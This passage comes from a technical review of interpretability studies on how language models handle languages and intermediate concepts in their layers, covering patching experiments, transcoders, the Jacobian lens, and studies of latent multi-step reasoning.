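- the hidden state for a different sentence in the same good direction;
- the average over all sentences in the good direction;
- the difference between the averages for the good and bad directions, which they added to the existing hidden state.

Only the first contains the sentence's content. If all four work equally well, the patch has supplied something general, such as the language to write in. If the first works better than the second, the patch has supplied content.

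In Gemma 3 4B, patches had little effect before layer 15. From that layer on, patches taken from translations into English moved the output sharply towards the English reference translation. When the donor was the same sentence, the score on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words from 0 to 100, rose by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. When the donor was a different sentence, it rose by 7.8 and 28.5 points. Across the six pairs of directions in this test, 68% to 94% of the outputs ended up in English, so the switch to English is independent of the content.

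Content began to matter one layer later. When both directions had the same target language, a donor with the right sentence raised the score by 1.79 points at layer 17, and one with the wrong sentence lowered it by 2.35. On the reading questions, accuracy with the right donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the wrong donor it stayed at about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The patched run also tended to repeat the donor run's answer, so part of the copied content may be just the letter of the chosen option. Ravisankar and colleagues found such an effect when they copied from unrelated questions with the same correct letter.

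Patches switched outputs to other target languages much later, mostly at layers 22 to 24, and less often. A patch from a Chinese translation into a Khmer one switched 44% of outputs to Chinese. Patching between closely related languages had very little effect, switching 12% of outputs from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same three stages at different depths, though in Llama the change to English was gradual.

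| Study | Task and model | Order at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Word translation, Llama-2 7B | Output language (layer 12), concept (from layer 16) |
| Fierro and colleagues | Factual questions, XGLM and EuroLLM | Relation, output language, answer |
| Qian and Scherrer | Sentence translation, Gemma 3 4B | English (layer 16), content (layer 17), other target languages (about layer 24) |

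The last row does conflict with the first, because in the last row content comes before the specific target language. This may be partly because Dumas and colleagues switched the output to Italian. Qian and Scherrer also found early switches to widely used languages written in the Latin alphabet, and interpret the signal at layer 16 as a default to English and similar languages.

The studies also measured different outputs. Dumas and colleagues looked only at the next token, while Qian and Scherrer had the model write a whole translation but patched only the first step. At every later step, the model could still read the original instruction to write in Nynorsk and switch back to that language. A patch near the last layer can change little beyond the first token, so the low rates for related languages don't show that the model hasn't yet chosen between them.

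The word "default" also goes beyond what the main experiment shows. All the donors in that test came from prompts that asked for English, so they unsurprisingly carried a signal to write English. It is still unclear why this signal works at layer 16 while a signal for Chinese or Russian doesn't work until about layer 24. English might be the default, or the model might resolve its most familiar languages sooner. Patching from a prompt that asks for Russian could distinguish between these explanations, since English output at layer 16 would then show that English is the default.

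Qian and Scherrer's logit-lens readings offer some support for it. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose to 47% at layer 22 and then fell to 3%. But the source sentence was in English, and the lens may favour English anyway.

In the late layers, the average donor did better than the donor with the right sentence, by 4.81 chrF++ points at layer 32. It had no such advantage on xCOMET, a measure of translation quality that depends less on exact wording. An averaged hidden state can therefore improve a score without containing any information about the particular sentence, which is a reason for some care with averages in general. Dumas and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem, because they measured the probability of a particular word that the rest of the prompt didn't supply.

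### Features and transcoders

A patch replaces everything in a hidden state at once. To find out which part of it matters, researchers try to split it into features. A **feature** is a direction in the hidden state together with a number for how strongly it is present in a given text. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them:

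$$\hat h = \sum_f a_f(h)\, d_f + b$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f(h)$ is its strength, which is zero for most features, and $b$ is a constant. A feature that is active whenever a text is about flowers, in any language, suggests a shared concept.

Qian and Scherrer used such a dictionary to check at which layer patching starts to transfer content. They divided the features of each donor state into those active for at least 90% of the sentences and those specific to a few. Removing the specific features at layer 16 improved the patched output by 4.60 points. Removing them worsened it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 at layer 28. Sentence-specific features therefore become useful at the layer where patching first transfers content. This result holds only for Gemma, where the dictionary reproduced the hidden states well. They left the test out for Llama because the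 relative error was too large.

An autoencoder describes what a hidden state contains but not how the model computes it. A **transcoder** instead learns to predict the output of a feed-forward step from its input, using a small number of features. In a **cross-layer transcoder**, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. In a 12-layer model, this gives 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 possible pairs of read and write layers.

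Researchers can replace the feed-forward steps with the transcoder and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which runs from the input tokens through features to the output token. If prompts in several languages lead through the same features in the middle of the graph, the model apparently uses the same steps for all of them.

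### Training on different mixes of languages

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* applied this method to models that the researchers had trained themselves, which let them vary the share of English in the training text. The text was in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of it. One further mix had no English. The researchers used two designs, with 177 million and 68 million parameters, and compared the results with Llama 3.2 1B.

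Besides the features shared across languages in the middle layers, the models had features specific to one language, mainly in the late layers. A few of these late features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language, so they seem to represent the language itself more than any content. A linear formula could predict their strength from features in the early layers. Information about the language must therefore pass through the middle layers alongside the shared content.

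To test whether the late features control the output language, the researchers set the late features for one language to zero and added those that a translated prompt had activated. The right answer in the new language rose considerably in the ranking, but moving it to first place usually required changing more features or searching for the right strengths. This supports separability, though less cleanly than Dumas and colleagues' patches, which changed the language of the answer without any tuning.

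The paper's abstract first described a "pivot language" and, in a later version, "shared" representations. The second wording is safer because the English-free model's shared features had the same structure as those of the other models.

The mix did have some influence. As the share of English grew, the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%. A model may therefore form a shared space whatever the mix, and the dominant language may then pull that space towards itself. This would explain why both the lens studies and the patching studies find English in Llama and Gemma, without implying that sharing requires English. English also had fewer always-active late features than the other languages. The researchers suggest that a model needs fewer signals to write in its default language,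 citing Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) in support.

The models did better in English even when training was balanced, though one might expect shared content to make them equally good in every language. To find out why, the researchers trained the balanced model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and found that features changed most in the last layer. They conclude that the weakness comes less from missing shared content than from difficulty turning it into words, and partly from the vocabulary, which splits Arabic words into many pieces that the early layers have to reassemble. The first conclusion is plausible, but training on text in a single language would change the late features most anyway, because they raise the probability of that language's tokens.

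The transcoders also have weaknesses. The researchers stopped training them once they explained more than 70% of the variation in the outputs and used about ten features at a time. The unexplained variation could contain language-specific information that the graphs don't show. With so few features allowed, training might also merge two similar directions, one for Arabic and one for German, into a single feature that looks shared. And because a transcoder imitates only the feed-forward steps, it doesn't explain how attention selects the information to move to the end of the prompt, where language and content arrive in the patching studies.

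It is also unclear how far the pattern extends to other models and dictionaries. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with the same five languages and found that shared features dominate the early layers. This is hard to reconcile with a simple sequence in which a model starts with separate languages and merges them in the middle. The early shared features might represent punctuation, numbers or text layout and have little to do with meaning. Changing a feature and observing what the model then writes in each language could settle this, but counting how many languages activate it can't.

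## Do the middle layers carry out steps of reasoning?

A model can represent a concept in its middle layers, and even share it across languages, without reasoning with it. To test whether later layers build on such a concept, researchers usually ask questions that need two facts and an immediate answer, so the model can't write out intermediate steps. For example, to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could work out that the state is Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. It could also have learned to link Dallas with Austin directly, since many texts mention both.

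### Two-step questions

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, searched for the intermediate answer in the three sizes of Llama-2. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and read the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They compared this with the probability when the prompt named a different song, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, the right song gave the higher probability in 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, where chance would give 50%. To test the second step, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the probability of that first token.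 At the best layer, this moved the model's answer closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 61% to 65% of prompts, and larger models did no better.

In the smallest model, both effects occurred together in up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues call this moderate evidence of two-step reasoning. However, the effects' individual rates were 71% and 64%, so they would occur together in about 45% of prompts (0.71 × 0.64) even if they were independent. The 71% also comes from the model's last layer, where the lens gives the probability that "Stevie" is the next word, so it provides little evidence about the middle layers.

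The results varied widely by type of question. In the largest model, both effects appeared in more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. All three models did well on questions that identify a country by its president and ask for its national anthem. The researchers think their figures may be a lower bound, because they looked for each step at only one layer and one position.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried harder to exclude shortcuts. They started with 82,020 questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and dropped any that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" might not need to identify John Lennon as an intermediate step.

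They also replaced the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that lets the model describe a hidden state in its own words. They copied the state into a second prompt, which listed names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and ended with a placeholder. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted him as present in the copied state. They looked for the intermediate answer at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and for the final answer at the end of the prompt. For questions that the models answered correctly, the results were as follows:

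| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer found | Average first layer | Final answer found | Average first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

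In every model tested, the intermediate answer appears before the final answer, as a two-step process requires. The exact layers are less certain, because the copied state passes through more layers before the model describes it. If the state encoded only "the performer of Imagine", those extra layers might convert it to "John Lennon" during the test.

The researchers also examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They suspected that the first step sometimes finishes too late, after the layers that could have retrieved the second fact. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later in these cases, though in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. They took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between processed it a second time. For up to 66% of the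 wrong answers, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. The result fits their explanation, and the method resembles Ng's repetition of middle layers. But each model has hundreds of pairs of layers to try, so some of the corrections may be luck.

None of this shows that the final answer depends on the intermediate one. Testing that requires replacing the intermediate answer with another and seeing whether the final answer changes. Anthropic did this for the Dallas question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using features from a cross-layer transcoder. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which the model used alongside the two-step route.

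### How the Jacobian lens works

Circuit studies need a trained dictionary of features, and someone has to work out what each feature means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the **Jacobian lens**, a less laborious way to find and replace intermediate concepts. The lens finds directions in a hidden state that would, on average, make the model more likely to produce a given word, immediately or later in the text.

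Suppose one adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ and lets the model continue. The final hidden state at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one, changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{t'}^{(L)} \approx \frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a *d* × *d* matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final hidden state changes with one number in the middle-layer state. It varies with the text, because later layers treat the same vector differently in different contexts. The researchers therefore average it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

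$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

They then multiply a hidden state by this average and apply the model's output step:

$$\mathrm{JLens}\left(h^{(\ell)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(J_\ell h^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

When $t'$ equals $t$, the final hidden state is the earlier one plus all the later updates, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of those updates. The logit lens keeps only the identity. When $t'$ is a later position, there is no identity term, and the whole effect passes through attention. The Jacobian lens includes both cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one added noise to some readings.

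The toy model shows why they average over many texts. Its output rows were (1, 0, 0) for "flower" and (0, 1, 0) for 花, and its hidden state was (2, 1, 5). The next layer moved the 5 from the third number to the second, which made 花 the answer. Say the layer does this in only 2% of contexts, such as requests for Chinese, and changes nothing in the others. The average Jacobian is then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0.02\\0&0&0.98\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1.1\\4.9\end{pmatrix}$$

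If we ignore normalisation, the lens returns "flower" with 71% probability, even though the model is about to answer 花. The Jacobian for this prompt alone would have given (2, 6, 0), and so 花. Averaging removes most of what later layers do only in particular contexts, which helps the lens show an intermediate concept instead of the answer that follows from it.

It can't remove a step that later layers perform in every context. If the toy layer always moved the third number to the second, the average Jacobian would be the same as the tuned lens's map in the earlier example, and the lens would read out 花 directly.

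### How the lenses compare

The researchers compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns to reproduce the model's final prediction. They wrote six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and scored how highly each lens ranked this concept.

The Jacobian lens scored best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions but substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic and rhyme. On one question, the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it gave word fragments in the layers below. The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 of 100 onwards, so "Mars" never came first.

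The lenses ranked differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens did best and the Jacobian lens worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The researchers see the Jacobian lens's poor result as a strength, since a lens meant to reveal intermediate steps shouldn't show the answer early. Removing the Jacobian lens's directions also disturbed the model's answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing the other two lenses' directions.

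They found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity in the first third of the layers. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the learned constant, which is the same for every text. This is another reason to distrust common words in early tuned-lens readings.

All six sets favour a lens that returns single words, because the researchers chose intermediate concepts that are single tokens. On the open models in *Silent Dissent*, neither this lens nor the logit lens was consistently better. Anthropic has released the lens's code and a demonstration on open models, but ran its main experiments on Claude models, whose weights aren't public.

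### The J-space

Each row of $U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token, which the researchers call a J-lens vector. They define the **J-space** as everything one can build by adding a small number of these vectors with positive weights:

$$h_J = \sum_{v \in S} c_v\, (U J_\ell)_v, \qquad c_v \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $S$ is a set of tokens, $c_v$ is the weight of token $v$, and $k$ is usually at most 25. Without a limit on the number of J-lens vectors, they could reproduce almost any hidden state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries. The part of a hidden state outside the J-space is what remains after the best fit with a few vectors, so its size depends partly on the choice of $k$.

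The researchers number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of the model's depth. Up to about layer 38, the readings are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, some words stay at the top of the readings across neighbouring positions in the text, and these words often differ from the next word. After that, the readings show the next word instead. In the middle range, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

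### Swapping spiders for ants

To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers swapped one for another. Let $V$ be a matrix with two J-lens vectors as its columns, one for the original concept and one for its replacement. They measured how much of each vector the hidden state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state alone:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

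where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position, Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the answer changed as expected in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

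The vector for "ant" might partly encode the number 6, in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers, such as 8 for 6, and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If both swaps had acted through the number, they should have worked at the same layers.

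Another objection is that J-lens vectors are by definition directions with a strong effect on the output, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes the output. This objection has some force when the model just outputs the name of the swapped-in concept. It explains the spider result less well, because the vector for "ant" should make the model output "ant", but the model output "6".

To test whether the J-space has a special role in reasoning, the researchers found a direction for each concept without using the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, with about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a part outside. Over 90 questions, swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, and swapping the outside part did so in 28%. When they swapped the outside part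 but held the concept's J-space components at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the outside part's effect therefore seems to depend on later layers writing the concept into the J-space.

In arithmetic, several steps appear in sequence. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71 and 42 first about eight layers later, while 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching supported the same order. A direct link between the question and its answer wouldn't produce 21 and 42 as intermediate results.

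The lens also found words the model was planning to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-space before it began the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "the morning light", which also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning".

### One concept, several questions

In the France example, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all the answers changed to match. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that the answer about currency became "Yuan". It argues that if the model had a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

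This argument works well for the France example, but swaps were less reliable across the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Countries worked best and number words worst. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may represent small numbers in another form. Because these prompts named the country or animal outright, the test shows that later layers can use a concept for several purposes, but not that the model inferred the concept.

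### English steps in a Chinese answer

The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). It answered 大 ("big"), and the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the English words for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"). This goes further than the lens readings from Llama-2, because changing the English reading also changed the Chinese answer.

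It doesn't show that the model reasons in English. The vector for "big" is the direction that makes the model more likely to write "big", and a language-neutral concept of size could lie in much the same direction. The vector for 大 might lie close to it too. Swapping the Chinese vectors and measuring how much they overlap with the English ones would help distinguish these possibilities. The paper's phrase "shared representation aligned with English" fits the evidence better than its suggestion that the model in some sense "thinks in English".

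In a second experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language such as Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence.

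The results were similar across eight passages. The model therefore seems to represent Spanish as a topic separately from whatever makes it write in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, including those that the swap didn't affect. So even with this lens, a correct reading doesn't show that the model is using the concept for the task.

Sometimes information appears in the J-space only when the task requires it. When the researchers gave the model text with lines of a fixed width, it continued the text and broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

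### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words, to avoid deleting the answer itself. When the removal covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the removal changed the model's next-word predictions much less.

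They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. It did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammatical acceptability, finding the odd word out and extracting answers from a passage. It did much worse on two-step questions, translation, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher, and scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on these. They conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing.

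The tasks the model could still do also required it only to choose between options or find the answer in the text, while the tasks it failed required it to produce the answer itself. Sparing the next word doesn't protect a word that a summary needs three sentences later. The removal may therefore impair the model's ability to produce content words, whether or not finding them takes reasoning. The trivia result is some evidence for this, since many trivia questions require only a single fact.

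Results on school-level maths problems suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, even though writing out the working involves producing a lot of text. This result would be expected if the J-space held intermediate results that the model could instead write down. The loss of translation ability is harder to interpret. Translation may use concepts in the J-space, or removing word directions may damage any task that consists of finding the right words.

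### What the Jacobian lens misses

The lens can find only concepts the model can put into words, and its basic form finds only those with single-token names. A concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. An appendix extends the method to longer phrases, but the researchers think this extension could be improved. A reading is also an unordered list. It may include "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it doesn't show how the model connects them, and reasoning depends on such connections. At some positions, the researchers couldn't make sense of the top words.

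More than 90% of the variation in the hidden states lies outside the J-space. Some of it probably concerns grammar and bookkeeping, since the sparse-autoencoder features outside the J-space are mostly of this kind. In the swap experiments, the part inside the J-space had more effect than the rest, despite being much smaller. But these experiments covered only named concepts, so they can't rule out that the model also reasons with unnamed ones.

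The first third of the layers may be unreadable because they contain no concepts that the model could verbalise, or because the lens fails there. To investigate, the researchers gave the model sentences in which one input vector was a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the hidden state changed in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other. They measured this without the lens, so something in the model seems to change where the lens readings become clear.

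The results from Patchscopes are hard to reconcile with an early stage that contains no such concepts. Biran and colleagues found intermediate answers on average between 14% and 34% of the way through their models, mostly within the range where the Jacobian lens finds almost nothing. The two methods were tested on different models, and the Patchscopes test may itself complete the first step of reasoning. Even so, the Jacobian lens's failure to find a concept in an early layer isn't good evidence that the concept is absent.

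### Mathematics in eleven languages

Reasoning models may reach an answer before they write it down. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used 250 school maths problems in 11 languages and a set of much harder competition problems.

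They cut off the model's written working at various points and made it answer immediately. With no working at all, it solved about 20% of the school problems in widely used languages. To exclude answers that the model had already written down, they calculated a latent reasoning score:

$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\left(1 - g(r)\right)\,dr$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of the working that the model could see, $a(r)$ is its accuracy, and $g(r)$ is the share of its correct answers that already appeared in that fraction. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in French and 0.30 in Swahili. On the competition problems, no score was above 0.06 in any language.

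The score is only a rough measure of internal reasoning. Half of the written working may contain everything except a final addition, so an early answer can still depend heavily on what has been written. The score also depends on when a model writes its answer. Nemotron-32B, another reasoning model, was more accurate on the school problems but scored only 0.11 in English, because it often wrote the answer early and then kept checking it.

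The models might also have remembered the answers. When Liu and colleagues changed one number in problems that the models had solved without writing out their working, the old answer still appeared in about 30% of cases, so memory plays some part. They take the other cases as evidence that the models recalculated. But the test counted only matches with the old answer, so the models may have got the changed problems wrong in those cases. The researchers also reworded the problems, and the largest model still solved 76% to 91% of them, depending on the language, which is better evidence of recalculation.

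The researchers used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer through each model's layers. Within each model, the curves were very similar in all 11 languages, and the researchers conclude that the internal process is largely the same whatever the language. However, the answers are numerals, which are written identically in every version of the problem, and the curves show only when the answer becomes readable. A model that calculated differently in Swahili and English could produce the same curves if it turned its results into numerals at the same depth. Following the intermediate results of each calculation would be a stronger test.

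Hidden states for widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, were also closer to the English ones than those for Swahili or Telugu were. In German, this was true even for problems the model got wrong, so the similarity doesn't come only from reaching the same answer. The researchers see the similarity as a sign of an "English-centered" process, but it could equally come from a space that several well-trained languages share.

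### Counting letters

A model may also hold the information it needs and still answer wrongly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Many answered "1" most of the time.

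The researchers then trained linear classifiers to recover the count from the hidden state at the end of the word. The classifiers were more than 80% accurate at most layers, including on words that weren't in their training data, and were equally accurate whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information apparently gets lost before that point.

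The paper says that the models often compute the correct answer internally. The classifiers support only the weaker conclusion that the hidden states contain the information needed for the answer, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each letter. A hidden state that records how a word is spelled would let one classifier count its *p*'s and another its *a*'s, even if the model never selected the letter in the question and counted it.

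When a model answered wrongly, Datta and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how much more probable its answer was than the correct one. This gap grew most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention step added about 9 percentage points and the last feed-forward step about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward step added about 7.5 points and attention added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that late layers suppress the right answer.

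The gap would grow in much the same way even if the right answer had never been ahead. The researchers selected prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the end. A lens that gives little probability to any number in the middle layers will also show almost no gap there. Patching offers some independent support, since restoring one late attention head in Qwen to its state from a run on the original question made the correct answer less likely. This shows that part of the model lowers the probability of the correct answer, but not that earlier layers had computed it.
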